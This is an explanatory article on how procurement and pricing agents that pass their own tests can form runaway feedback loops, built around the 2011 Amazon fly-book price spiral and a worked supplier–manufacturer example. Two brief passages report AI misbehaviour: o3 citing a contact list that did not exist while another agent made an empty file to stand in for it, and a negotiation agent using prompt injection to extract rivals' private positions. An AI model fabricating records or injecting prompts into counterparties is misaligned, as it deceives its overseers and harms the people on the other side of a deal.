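# How AI agents that pass their own tests can fail together: feedback loops between procurement and pricing systems

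## Automated buying and selling, and what a test of one agent measures

Many companies now leave part of their routine buying and selling to agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings, decide and act without a person approving each step. A procurement agent decides what a company buys, how much and when. A pricing agent sets and changes a company's selling prices. An agent may follow a fixed one-line rule or run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The agent on the other side of a deal is called the counterparty and often belongs to another company.

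Suppose a manufacturer runs a procurement agent and its supplier runs a pricing agent, and each company approved its own agent after testing it alone. The procurement agent orders extra stock whenever the price of a part rises, because rising prices have often come before shortages. The pricing agent raises the price whenever orders rise, because rising orders usually mean strong demand. A chance price increase therefore leads to a larger order, which leads to a higher price, and this cycle can continue even though nobody needs more of the part than before.

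This pair is invented, but something similar happened in 2011, when two bookselling programs raised the price of a single book to $23.7 million. Such failures fall between software testing, which deals with whether a program does what its makers intended, and control theory, a branch of engineering that deals with systems whose outputs come back to them as inputs.

### How far companies have automated pricing and buying

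The evidence on pricing is firmer. *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026), a Bank of England article, reports on a survey of more than 1,600 British firms over the three months to January 2026. It puts the share using market-responsive pricing, meaning algorithms, including AI, that adjust prices to data on demand, capacity or competitors' prices, at 21%. Firms' plans would raise that to 31% within a year. The survey counted simpler rules separately, such as automatic adjustments when stock levels change, but a program that applies such a rule unsupervised is also a pricing agent. The article is about consumer prices, however, so it gives little idea of how often one company's software sets the price another company pays.

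Software also changes prices more often than people did. Lombardelli and Patel found that about 15% of British hotel room rates changed at least once a month in 2005, compared with roughly 80% now. Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy (2026), in *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks*, cite research from 2019 in which American retail prices stayed fixed for roughly half as long as they had a decade earlier. Frequency matters for feedback loops because two agents that respond to each other every hour go through as many rounds in a day as two monthly ones do in two years.

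Buying appears to be less automated, and the evidence on it is thinner. The research firm Gartner surveyed 213 procurement executives at large organisations in March and April 2026. Only 18% of the organisations had fully defined when AI may act alone and when a person must approve (Gibson, 2026, *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement*). That figure does not show how many agents are placing orders, but other surveys suggest that buyers are cautious. BCG's *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement* reports a 2026 survey of more than 200 buyers and managers of technology purchasing, in which a clear majority of companies kept a person in control. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports a smaller survey of 60 technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. None of those companies fully allowed AI to act alone,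 and every wholesaler among them restricted its agents to looking up information.

A few weeks later, however, *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026), from the same trade publication, reported that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were running AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms. The two reports are hard to reconcile. The 60 executives may have come from other companies, or an agent that negotiates within preset limits may not have counted as fully autonomous. The surveys also asked about AI, so they probably missed older stock-control programs that reorder without approval whenever the shelf runs low.

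Agents can become linked without anyone deciding to link them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in several industries for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, and found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents to one another by design. But they add a caution, directly relevant to procurement and pricing, that if a supplier or customer uses an agent on its end of an exchange, a company's own agent becomes part of a larger system that the company does not control and may not know about.

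### Component tests and system tests

A component test examines one agent alone. The tester chooses inputs, which for a pricing agent might be last year's orders or a script in which orders rise by 50% in a single week. The tester then runs the agent on those inputs and compares its outputs with a specification of what the agent must and must not do. The specification might require that the price never fall below cost, that it rise when orders exceed stock, and that it move by no more than 5% a day. The agent passes if every output satisfies the specification.

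Agents built on language models complicate the last step, because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers on validating such systems, points out that the tester has to repeat each case and decide how much variation is acceptable (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026).

However many times the test is repeated, last year's orders stay the same whatever price the agent sets. If the agent doubles its price in the third week of the test, the orders for the fourth week arrive exactly as they did in the original year, when the price had not doubled. A component test measures how the agent responds to given conditions, but not how the agent affects those conditions.

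Testing a part once, on its own, is reasonable for most software. A routine that converts euros into dollars gives the same answer in a test as in a billing system, so nobody needs to examine it again once it is installed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the general principle that testers rely on the assurance gained at each level of assembly and, at the next level, test only what that level adds. This depends on a part behaving much the same once installed as it did in its test, which is harder to count on when its input is the live output of another agent.

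A system test runs the agents together over many rounds and lets them react to one another. For the manufacturer and the supplier, the tester would connect copies of the two agents, start them at an ordinary price and stock level, raise the price by 1%, and leave them running for several hundred rounds. The specification for the pair might require that the price return to near its starting point, or that the manufacturer's total spending stay within a budget. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling the agents as the organisation will deploy them, in a closed environment, and running them for multiple rounds, because these failures take time to develop. They acknowledge that this is harder than testing agents one at a time. It is harder still when the agents belong to different companies, because neither company has a copy of the other's agent.

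Integration tests come between component tests and system tests, and check that parts work together. Classical practice combines component tests with integration tests over what Mirto and colleagues call "a bounded set of interactions". An integration test of the procurement and pricing agents might confirm that an order arrives in the right format and that the pricing agent returns a valid quotation. The pair in the example would pass, since every order and quotation is well formed even as the price becomes absurd.

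It is not known how often companies stop at component tests. One global systems integrator told BCG about a 12-month procurement project in which engineers tested each component in isolation and then joined them into a single system. This is only one anecdote, and it is unclear what testing followed.

### Feedback loops and loop gain

In a feedback loop, an agent's output changes its own later input. In the cases that matter here, the output affects the input through another agent. The supplier's price affects the manufacturer's order, which affects the supplier's next price.

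Some loops reduce disturbances, which is called damping feedback. For example, a thermostat measures the temperature of a room and runs the heater harder the colder the room is. If someone opens a window and the temperature falls 4 degrees below the setting, the heater warms the room, and at the next measurement the temperature is only 1 degree below. After one trip around the loop, the disturbance is a quarter of its original size.

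A microphone held near its own loudspeaker can produce amplifying feedback. The microphone picks up a small noise, the amplifier strengthens it, and the loudspeaker sends it back into the microphone. If the noise returns louder than it was the first time, it gets louder with each pass, and within a moment a howl fills the room.

Loop gain measures the difference. It is the factor by which a small disturbance grows or shrinks on each trip round the loop. The thermostat in the example has a loop gain of 0.25. If the gain *g* stays constant, a disturbance of size *d* becomes *d* × *gⁿ* after *n* trips, so it grows if the gain is above 1 and shrinks if the gain is below 1. With a gain of 1.2, a price that starts 1% above its normal level is about 6% above it after ten trips and about 38% above it after twenty. With a gain of 0.8, the same price is about 0.1% above normal after ten trips.

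In a runaway loop, the gain stays above 1 until something outside the loop, or a limit inside it, stops the growth. In the sound system, the howl levels off because the amplifier's power is limited. Prices on a website may have no comparable limit unless somebody has set one.

The same kind of equipment can form a damping loop or an amplifying one, depending on how it is set up. With the volume turned down, the microphone and loudspeaker have a gain below 1, and a cough into the microphone dies away as a faint echo. A thermostat's loop can amplify errors if the heater is too powerful and the sensor too slow. A room that was 4 degrees too cold becomes 5 degrees too hot, then 6 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing even though every correction is in the right direction.

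In a loop of two agents, the gain is the product of the two responses. If the procurement agent orders 2% more than normal for each 1% that the price is above normal, and the pricing agent charges 0.6% more than normal for each 1% of extra orders, the gain is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A price 1% too high then leads to orders 2% too high, which lead to a price 1.2% too high, and the price keeps climbing. If the same procurement agent buys from another supplier, whose pricing agent charges only 0.4% more for each 1% of extra orders, the gain is 0.8 and the disturbance dies out. A component test of the procurement agent could measure its response of 2 very accurately, but the buyer still couldn't tell from that result whether a disturbance would grow or die out.

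Sound engineers have long measured both conditions. According to a technical note from the audio manufacturer Rane, every typical sound system has one response when the microphone is isolated from the loudspeaker and another when the two are coupled. In Rane's example, the isolated system treats all frequencies alike, so its response is a flat line. When sound can return to the microphone after a two-millisecond delay, the same system's response has peaks. The flat line is a correct measurement of the isolated system, just as a passed component test is a correct measurement of an isolated agent.

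### What counts as an interaction failure

An interaction failure occurs when agents that each meet their own specification cause harm by acting on one another. People often use similar words for three other problems, which have different remedies.

A bug is a fault in one agent, and repairing that agent fixes it. If the supplier's pricing agent misplaces a decimal point and charges $4,000 for a $40 part, its output violates its specification. A component test with suitable inputs will expose the fault, even with no buyer present.

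One agent's error can also pass down a chain of agents. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure, and in their account it always starts when a single agent makes a mistake and the next agent accepts it as valid input. They cite a study by Barrak of a chain in which one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. Another case comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 model referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the contents, while people repeatedly told them that there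 was no list. Each agent involved made the problem worse, but an investigator can still trace it to o3's false statement.

PYMNTS describes an MIT-led research competition in which AI agents conducted more than 180,000 negotiations. One successful entrant made opposing agents reveal their private negotiating positions through prompt injection, which means planting text that a language model will follow as an instruction. Such an attack requires an adversary to design the hostile input, and defences against it try to recognise or block such inputs.

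The manufacturer's and supplier's agents both followed their specifications, they exchanged no false statements, and nobody meant any harm. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, with no single decisive step. They conclude that responsibility for such harm can only belong to the participating agents as a group.

A price ceiling in either agent would have stopped the climb, so there is some reason to treat the failure as a bug in specifications that let a price rise without limit. But the supplier's agent would work well with customers who buy less when prices go up, as most do, and the manufacturer's agent would work well with a supplier whose prices respond less to orders. Whether either specification is bad depends on what the other agent does, and the people who wrote it did not have that information.

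## Two bookselling programs and a $23.7 million price

In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on how flies develop. The book was out of print, but biologists in the field still consulted it regularly. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91.

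Eisen (2011) describes in his blog post *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he first thought the price was a joke and then followed the page for days. Later accounts of the case rely mostly on that post.

### The prices Eisen recorded

The new copies belonged to two established independent sellers, profnath, with over 8,000 customer ratings, and bordeebook, with over 125,000. On the first day profnath asked $1,730,045.91, and Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011) gives bordeebook's price as $2,198,177.95. When Eisen reloaded the page the next day, both prices were close to $2.8 million and less than $5,000 apart. By the end of that day bordeebook's price had risen to $3,536,675.57, which was 1.270589 times profnath's price, the same ratio as on the first day.

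For the next week, the prices followed the same pattern every day. First profnath's price changed to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just below it. The prices stayed close for several hours, and then bordeebook's rose to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Eisen concluded that both sellers were using pricing programs, and that neither program checked whether its prices were sensible.

CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) dates his observations from 8 to 18 April. On 18 April bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Somebody at profnath had presumably noticed the problem, but neither the sellers nor Amazon answered CNN's questions. Bordeebook's price soon fell to $134.97, which is 1.270589 times $106.23 and suggests that its program was still following the same rule. If profnath's program had also gone back to its old rule, bordeebook's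 price would have passed $23.7 million again in about 51 days.

The price did rise again, although probably for a different reason. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found it at $237.19 on 23 April. Two days later CNN found a new copy at $976.98, and Eisen thought that another escalation had begun. But one cycle a day from $134.97 would have brought the price to only about $562 by then. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reported on 26 April that profnath had dropped out, so there was no loop, and that bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy. In the MetaFilter thread *Your price is lifting mine higher* (2011), an anonymous commenter had found bordeebook asking exactly $956.98 for an unrelated book, which is weak evidence that this was a default price.

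### The arithmetic of the spiral

Suppose bordeebook's price is *b* at the start of a cycle. The program at profnath sets its price to 0.9983 × *b*. The program at bordeebook then sets its price to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × *b*, which is about 1.2684 × *b*. Each cycle raises the price by 26.8%, so after *n* cycles it is *b* × 1.2684ⁿ. A cycle took one day, so the price doubled every ln 2 / ln 1.2684, or about 2.9, days.

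Under this formula, ten cycles multiply a price by 10.78, which turns $2,198,177.95 into about $23,698,697. That is only $41 more than the peak price Eisen recorded on 18 April. Such a small error, after a rise of more than $21 million, is strong evidence that neither program changed its multiplier during the ten days.

Nobody recorded how the spiral began. If bordeebook's price started at $50, it took about 45 cycles to reach $2.2 million, which puts the start in late February. The $50 is an assumption, but starting at $100 would shorten the period by only three days. From $50, the price would have passed $1,000 within two weeks and stayed above that level for about a month before anyone in Eisen's laboratory saw it.

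This case was slow because the prices changed only once a day. Victor Rosenman, chief executive of Feedvisor, which sells automatic pricing to Amazon sellers, told CNN that such programs may change a price a few times a day or a few times an hour. Going from $50 to $23.7 million takes 55 cycles, which is almost eight weeks at one cycle a day but a little over two days at one cycle an hour.

### Why each seller might have chosen its rule

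Profnath presumably used its rule because it had a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price by a very small margin, such as $9.98 against $10.00.

Bordeebook's rule is more puzzling, because a seller that always charges more than the other would seem unlikely to make a sale. Eisen considered that some buyers might pay extra for a seller with so many good ratings, but he thought this was risky to rely on. He preferred the explanation that bordeebook did not have the book. In that case, it had listed a copy because profnath had one, and if a customer ordered it, bordeebook would buy profnath's copy and send that. Its price would therefore have to be well above profnath's to leave a profit.

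This is a guess about a company that never commented, but the size of the multiplier supports it. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, by Chen, Mislove and Wilson, reports that Amazon took a 15% commission in most product categories. A seller that charges 1.270589 times profnath's price and keeps 85% of it receives almost exactly 1.08 times profnath's price, which would leave 8% after buying profnath's copy, before shipping and smaller fees. A number that round looks like something a person chose. However, the study dates from 2016, and the calculation works only if bordeebook paid the same commission in 2011.

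In *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, rare-book dealer Dan Gregory (2011) describes a different motive. He writes that a seller who knows nothing about a $50 book may ask $55 for another copy to suggest that it is in better condition or comes from a better class of bookseller, and that some sellers rely on this.

Neither rule was unusual. Chen and colleagues followed 1,641 best-selling products in 2014 and 2015 and identified 543 sellers that were very likely using pricing programs. Some kept matching the lowest price. For one product, Amazon itself nearly always charged slightly more than the cheapest seller. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, cite research showing that simple rules are far more widespread in online retail than programs that learn. For their experiment, they built a pricing dashboard modelled on commercial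 ones that lets a user match a rival's price, undercut it or exceed it by a chosen amount.

### Testing each rule alone

Suppose a tester holds the rival's price at $100 and runs each rule for thirty days. The rule at profnath sets a price of $99.83 every day, which undercuts the rival by 17 cents. The rule at bordeebook sets a price of $127.06 every day, which is enough to buy the rival's copy and make a profit. If the tester then raises the rival's price to $110, they set prices of $109.81 and $139.76. Both rules pass the test because they do what their sellers wanted in each case.

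The dashboard that Hillenbrand and colleagues built includes a test of this kind. Before submitting a rule, the participant can type in a last price for each side, press a button and see what the rule would charge next. Like any component test, it shows whether the rule does what its author meant, but not how the rival would respond. (Prices in the experiment cannot run away in any case, because they must stay between 2 and 10.)

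Testing the two rules together reveals the problem quickly. If bordeebook's price starts at $100, it rises to $126.84 after one cycle, $160.89 after two and $204.08 after three. Neither seller could easily have run this test without the other's rule.

A component test could have produced an absurd price if the tester had entered an absurd one. Given a rival price of $1.73 million, bordeebook's rule returns about $2.2 million, and the tester might then have asked whether any book should cost that much. But a tester using realistic textbook prices would have no reason to try $1.73 million. Neither seller published a specification, so the conclusion that both rules pass depends on the aims Eisen attributed to them.

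### How small a markup starts the growth

More generally, if one seller charges *a* times its rival's price and the rival charges *m* times the first seller's price, each cycle multiplies both prices by *a* × *m*. This product is the loop gain, and the loop is stable when *a* × *m* < 1.

With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, bordeebook's would have had to stay below 1 / 0.9983, or about 1.0017, to keep the price from rising. That is a markup of 0.17%, or less than nine cents on a $50 book. Any larger markup makes the price grow without limit, though slowly if the markup is small.

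| bordeebook's markup over profnath's price | Product of the two multipliers | Effect at one cycle a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9993 | halves in about 2.7 years |
| 1% | 1.0083 | doubles in 84 days |
| 5% | 1.0482 | doubles in 15 days |
| 10% | 1.0981 | doubles in 7.4 days |
| 27.0589% (actual) | 1.2684 | doubles in 2.9 days |

To offset the actual markup, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21%. A seller that wants to be only slightly cheaper has no reason to cut its price that much, so almost any resale markup would have started a spiral.

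A product below 1 prevents growth, but it does not produce a sensible price. If both sellers undercut each other by 0.17%, the product is 0.9966, so the price halves about every 204 cycles and nothing stops it from falling toward zero. Gregory wrote that most automatically priced used books fall in price this way, often to a penny, and that the sellers make their money on shipping. Each rule in the fly-book case only multiplied the other seller's price, so the price did not depend on what the book had cost or what anyone would pay for it.

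### What Eisen could not observe

Eisen saw only the prices on the page. They are consistent with two fixed rules, but other rules could have produced the same prices. For example, profnath's program may have followed bordeebook's price, or it may have followed the lowest price among other new copies. With only two new copies on sale, both rules would have set the same price.

The difference would have mattered if a third seller had listed a new copy at $60. A program that followed the lowest rival price would have set profnath's price to $59.90. If bordeebook's program had kept following profnath, its price would have been $76.11, and both prices would have stayed there as long as the third seller kept to $60. The spiral may therefore have depended on an obscure book with few sellers as well as two incompatible rules. Chen and colleagues chose best-sellers because such products tend to have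 many sellers, so their study gives little idea of how often such spirals occur, though Eisen thought it impossible that he had found the only one.

The case is also unusually simple. Both rules were fixed, and neither program learned from the lack of buyers. There is no known sale at an inflated price, so the sellers probably lost only the chance to sell the book at an ordinary price. Because buyers could refuse to pay, the high price did not trigger any automatic purchase.

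### What a ceiling or a cost-based price would have changed

Rosenman told CNN that price ceilings and floors would easily have prevented the problem, and called their absence "a very basic mistake". He was selling a competing service, but the arithmetic supports his claim about ceilings. If profnath had set a maximum of $200, its price would have risen from $50 to that limit in about a week and stayed there. Bordeebook's price would then have stopped at $254.12, even without its own ceiling.

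A maximum price in either program is therefore enough to stop both prices from rising further. But it does not reduce the loop gain, so the prices would have stayed at several times their starting level until somebody noticed. A minimum price would have made no difference, because the prices were rising. Amazon's *What is Automate Pricing?*, a guide to its own repricing tool, lists the maximum price as optional. Amazon's *Manage automated pricing rules with SP-API*, which is for developers who connect their own software, tells them to set both a minimum and a maximum.

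If profnath had paid $40 for its copy and set its price 30% above that cost, it would have charged $52 whatever bordeebook charged. The price at bordeebook would have been $66.07, and neither price would have changed again.

The rule can give the rival's price some weight and still keep prices from spiralling. Suppose profnath had charged the average of $52 and its usual undercutting price. Only half of any change in bordeebook's price would then have reached profnath's price, so the loop gain would have been half of 1.2684, or about 0.63. Starting from $50, the prices would have settled at about $71 for profnath and $90 for bordeebook.

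The same remedy would not have worked for bordeebook if Eisen guessed correctly that it would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order. Profnath's price would then have been bordeebook's cost, so charging 1.270589 times that price would already have been cost-based pricing. Basing a price on cost breaks the loop only if the cost does not depend on the other agent's price.

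## A procurement agent and a pricing agent, worked through step by step

The two bookselling programs only followed each other's prices, so the spiral probably cost their owners little. A procurement agent and a pricing agent can do more damage, because the procurement agent buys at whatever price the pricing agent sets. The example below gives exact rules to an invented manufacturer and supplier, and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

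### The two rules

Suppose the manufacturer uses 1,000 parts a week and plans to order that many, and the supplier charges $100 a part. Each week the procurement agent places an order at the current price, and the pricing agent then sets the price for the following week. Their rules are:

- next price = current price × (orders ÷ planned orders)ᵃ
- orders = planned orders × (current price ÷ last week's price)ᵇ

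The exponent *a* sets how strongly the price responds to orders. With *a* = 0.5, orders 10% above plan raise the price by 4.9%, and orders on plan leave it unchanged. The exponent *b* sets how strongly orders respond to a change in price. With *b* = 3, a 1% price increase raises the order by about 3%, because the agent buys some of the parts for later weeks before they become more expensive (forward buying). After a price cut, the agent orders less than the factory needs and uses up stock, because the price may fall further.

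Putting the second rule into the first removes the orders from the calculation:

next price ÷ current price = (current price ÷ last week's price)ᵃᵇ

Taking logarithms turns the exponent into a multiplication:

ln(next price ÷ current price) = *ab* × ln(current price ÷ last week's price)

For small changes, the logarithm of a price ratio nearly equals the percentage change. Each price change is therefore about *ab* times the one before, so the loop gain is *ab*.

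Suppose a brief increase in the supplier's costs raises the price from $100 to $101. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 3, the gain is 1.5, so the next three increases are about 1.5%, 2.3% and 3.4%. After *n* more weeks, the logarithms of all the changes add up to ln 1.01 × (1.5ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) ÷ 0.5. For *n* = 10 the sum is 1.70, so the price is about 5.5 times the original. If *b* is 1.5 instead, the gain is 0.75 and the sum never exceeds ln 1.01 ÷ 0.25, so the price levels off at $104.06.

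| Weeks after the first rise | Price, *b* = 3 | Parts ordered, *b* = 3 | Price, *b* = 1.5 | Parts ordered, *b* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $101.00 | 1,030 | $101.00 | 1,015 |
| 2 | $104.84 | 1,069 | $102.33 | 1,008 |
| 4 | $114.02 | 1,163 | $103.08 | 1,005 |
| 6 | $137.73 | 1,405 | $103.51 | 1,003 |
| 8 | $210.68 | 2,149 | $103.75 | 1,001 |
| 10 | $548.19 | 5,592 | $103.89 | 1,001 |

The price of the fly book rose by the same 26.8% in every cycle. In this example, the rate of increase grows, from 1% at the start to 77% ten weeks later. Five weeks after that, a part would have cost about $47 million if nothing had stopped the two agents. But a manager who saw a 14% increase after four weeks might well attribute it to the market.

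The same rules can also push the price down. If the first change is a cut from $100 to $99, the manufacturer's agent orders less, the supplier's agent cuts the price further, and after ten more weeks a part costs about $18.

### Testing each agent with recorded data

To test the procurement agent alone, the manufacturer might replay five weeks of recorded prices: $100, $101, $103, $102 and $102. From the second week on, the agent orders 1,030, 1,061, 971 and 1,000 parts. It buys more when the price rises and less when the price falls, and its total is only 1.5% above plan.

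A longer recording would look even better. If the tester multiplies the weekly ratios of orders to planned orders, every price except the first and last cancels, and the result is (last price ÷ first price)ᵇ. When the price ends the year where it started, this product is exactly 1, so the large and small orders almost balance. The agent appears to shift purchases between weeks without adding to them.

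The supplier's tester replays recorded orders of 1,000, 1,040, 980 and 1,010 parts, and the pricing agent responds with prices of $100.00, $101.98, $100.96 and $101.46. In a harsher test, orders jump by 50% for one week and the price rises by 22%. The price then stays at that level because the scripted orders return to plan.

Both agents pass any reasonable specification for these inputs, and neither exponent is wrong by itself. The loop is stable for any *b* between 0 and 2 when *a* = 0.5, and for any *a* below one third when *b* = 3. The small-gain theorem in control theory is a general version of this condition. The supplier's agent could also safely serve customers who order 1% less after a 1% price increase. Their *b* is −1, which makes the gain −0.5, so the price would rise 1%, fall 0.5%, rise 0.25% and so on, settling about 0.7% above its starting point.

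A stricter specification might limit price changes to 5% a week. That would prevent the explosive growth, but the price would still rise. Once it was rising by 5% a week, the procurement agent would order 16% more than planned, the pricing agent would calculate an increase of 7.6%, and the limit would reduce that to 5%. Repeated every week, this would double the price about every 14 weeks while both agents stayed within their specifications.

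### When only some buyers use the rule

So far the manufacturer has been the supplier's only customer. Now suppose that agents with *b* = 3 place a share *s* of the orders, and the other customers order their planned amounts whatever the price. Total orders, relative to plan, are (1 − *s*) + *s* × (price ratio)³. After a small price increase of *x* percent, orders are about 3*sx* percent above plan, and the pricing agent raises the price by half of that, or about 1.5*sx* percent. The gain near the start is therefore about 1.5*s*.

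In a pilot where such agents place 10% of the orders, the gain is 0.15. A 1% price increase leads to another increase of 0.15%, then one of 0.02%, and then stops. The pilot goes further than a component test because the supplier's real agent responds to real orders, but it would still give the manufacturer no cause for alarm. The market becomes unstable when such agents place more than two thirds of the orders.

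| Share of orders from these agents | Gain near the start | Total increase after a 1% rise | One-week price jump that starts a runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 1.2% | about 890% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 4% | 62% |
| 60% | 0.90 | 11% | 22% |
| 70% | 1.05 | grows without limit | any increase |

The last column reflects that the gain depends on the size of the disturbance. During a large price jump, the forward buyers' orders grow so much that their share of total orders also rises. At 60%, the market absorbs a 1% price increase but not a sudden 25% one. A test that starts with only a small disturbance would miss this failure.

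Just above the threshold, the price grows slowly. At a 70% share, it is only about 16% above its starting level after ten further weeks. The threshold also depends on the other customers. If they order 1% less for each 1% increase in price, the share has to exceed 75% before the loop runs away.

No single buyer has to be large. If ten manufacturers that each place 7% of a supplier's orders adopted the same purchasing software, each would correctly find that its own agent has little effect on the price. Reid and colleagues associate failures of this kind, which appear only across a whole population of agents, with open environments where no authority governs every participant. A single buyer could still get some warning from its pilot. If it measured a gain of 0.15 at a 10% share, it could multiply by ten to estimate a gain of 1.5 if every buyer used the same agent.

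### Full warehouses, empty budgets and late deliveries

A factory that uses 1,000 parts a week can't keep ordering 5,592 a week for long. Suppose the manufacturer is again the only customer and its warehouse has room for 3,000 extra parts. By week 8 of the runaway, the agent has bought 2,889 more parts than the factory has used. In week 9 it has room for only 111 more, so it orders 1,111 parts instead of 3,151. The price rises to $326 and stops there, because in week 10 the warehouse is full and the agent can order only what the factory uses.

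Once the price stops rising, the procurement agent has no reason to hold so much stock. Suppose it starts using up the stock and orders only 900 parts in week 11. The pricing agent responds to the weaker order by cutting the price 5%, to $309. The procurement agent's ordinary rule responds to the price cut by reducing the next order to 854 parts, and the gain of 1.5 now amplifies the fall. The price drops to $109 by week 17 and $60 by week 18. It stops falling at $39, when the warehouse is empty and the factory has to order its full 1,000 parts again.

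The factory used 1,000 parts in each of those weeks. Demand for its products and the supply of parts did not change, yet the price more than tripled and then fell to less than half its original level. The 3,000 extra parts cost the manufacturer about $517,000, or $172 each.

A budget can end the climb sooner. If the manufacturer budgets $1.3 million for thirteen weeks, enough for 1,000 parts a week at $100, its agent has about $104,000 left by week 8. It can afford 496 parts at the new price and none the week after. The supplier's rule multiplies the price by zero when a week has no orders. A component test would catch this absurd result only if the supplier's tester thought to enter zero orders.

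If the pricing agent reacts to orders a week late, one trip round the loop takes two weeks instead of one. The gain per trip is still 1.5, so the runaway still happens but takes about twice as long.

Slow deliveries make the reversal worse. Suppose parts arrive two weeks after the order and the procurement agent counts only the parts in the warehouse. In week 9 it finds 1,739 extra parts, because the previous week's order has not arrived, so it orders 2,261 parts instead of 1,111. By week 11 it has ordered about 4,260 extra parts for a space that holds 3,000, and the price has reached about $490 instead of $326. Ignoring undelivered orders also contributes to the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass up a supply chain.

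### How realistic the rules are

Forward buying is old and common, and there is good evidence on why buyers do it. *Leather Buying of Shoe Manufacturers* (Mack, 1956) found that American shoe manufacturers' leather deliveries between the world wars fluctuated by 3.7% of the average level per month, compared with 2.1% for the leather they used. Most manufacturers could have waited for firm shoe orders before buying leather. But standard leather kept well and cost little to store, and shoe prices were hard to change during a season, so a manufacturer who bought leather too late lost part of its profit. Mack calculated that perfect foresight of leather prices up to six months ahead would have added about 11 percentage points on average to the margin on shoes at the most favourable moments.

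Mack's account supports the form of the procurement agent's rule. The gain from buying early depends on how fast the price is changing, not on whether it is high or low, so the rule compares the price with last week's. She also noticed feedback, writing that expectations partly supported themselves because they influenced other buyers and led to purchases that seemed to confirm them. She thought confidence probably spread from firm to firm and grew the longer a price trend continued. If so, a fixed *b* understates the danger during a long rise.

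Mack's evidence also suggests a limit on purchases that the constructed agents lack, since a procurement agent has one only if someone programs it. Each trade had an accepted maximum for how many months' supply a firm should hold or have on order, and a manufacturer's bankers and suppliers helped to enforce it. Beyond that maximum, the risk rose so steeply that firms practically stopped extending their purchases.

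More recent cases show that buyers still act this way, but they do not show that a loop exists. *Grocers are forward buying to get ahead of price increases* (RetailWire, 2021) describes supermarkets ordering early as food manufacturers struggled to meet demand. *Will The Tariff-Driven Increase in Wholesale Sales Fade in The Months Ahead?* (Davis, 2025) reports that American wholesalers and their customers stockpiled goods in March 2025 to get ahead of tariffs. A government decision caused the increase these buyers expected, and their early orders did not raise the tariff, so any feedback had to come through suppliers' own prices.

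The rice market of 2008 comes closer to a runaway. World prices tripled between November 2007 and late April 2008, although there was no crop failure and supply was not especially tight. The US agriculture department's Economic Research Service attributed the increase to export restrictions, panic buying by several large importers, a weak dollar and record oil prices. Slayton (2009), in *Rice Crisis Forensics*, blamed decisions by the governments of India, Vietnam and the Philippines, none of which had meant to disrupt the world market. Prices then fell quickly, by more than 40% from their April peak, according to the agency's summary, *Factors Behind the Rise in Global Rice Prices in 2008*. But people made these decisions, not AI agents. It is also hard to say how much of the increase came from feedback, because export bans reduce the supply to other countries whatever buyers do.

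When the Philippines was again buying aggressively after the crisis, a commentary from the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, suggested that the country might be trying to order before prices rose further. It recommended that, if so, the country buy quietly over a longer period. In the constructed pair, that would amount to a smaller *b*.

There is less support for the supplier's rule. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that car dealers raised their markups during the COVID-19 pandemic, when their stocks were at record lows. But those were retailers responding to shortages, and a supplier with plenty of parts might not raise its price when orders rise. Sellers may also change their behaviour if they know customers stockpile. WashU Olin Business School's *Study looks at the best ways to resolve product shortages* (2023) describes a model in which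 stockpiling can benefit society if it leads firms to hold more stock before a disruption and raise prices more slowly during it.

Treating the exponents as constant is another simplification. The best hoarding policies that Li, He and colleagues derived for customers facing a supply disruption follow several patterns, depending on how quickly the market responds and recovers. The values 0.5 and 3 are therefore only illustrative. The algebra shows what happens if the product of the exponents exceeds 1, but it doesn't show how often this occurs in real pairs of agents.

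A more basic objection is that real prices do not depend only on their own recent changes. In the food price model in *The Food Crises* (2011), some traders follow trends and others buy or sell according to the gap between the price and its equilibrium. The trend followers alone would push the price towards infinity or zero, but the second group moderates them.

In the constructed pair, such a pull turns the steady climb in price into growing swings if the gain is 1.5. Suppose that, besides its usual response, the price closes half of its gap from $100 every week. After the initial 1% increase, the price peaks at 2.5% above $100, drops to 7% below it, and then climbs to 21% above it. With a gain of 0.75, the same pull brings the price back to $100 instead of leaving it at $104.

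Agents that learn may not do better than agents with fixed exponents. *Pricing during Disruptions* compares several pricing strategies for a firm that does not know exactly how its customers will react to a price change. A fixed price produced the steadiest orders but usually earned less than a simple strategy of adjusting the price. Strategies that also revised the firm's beliefs about its customers led to more variable orders and lower profit than the simple one.

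### The spiral-down effect in airline booking

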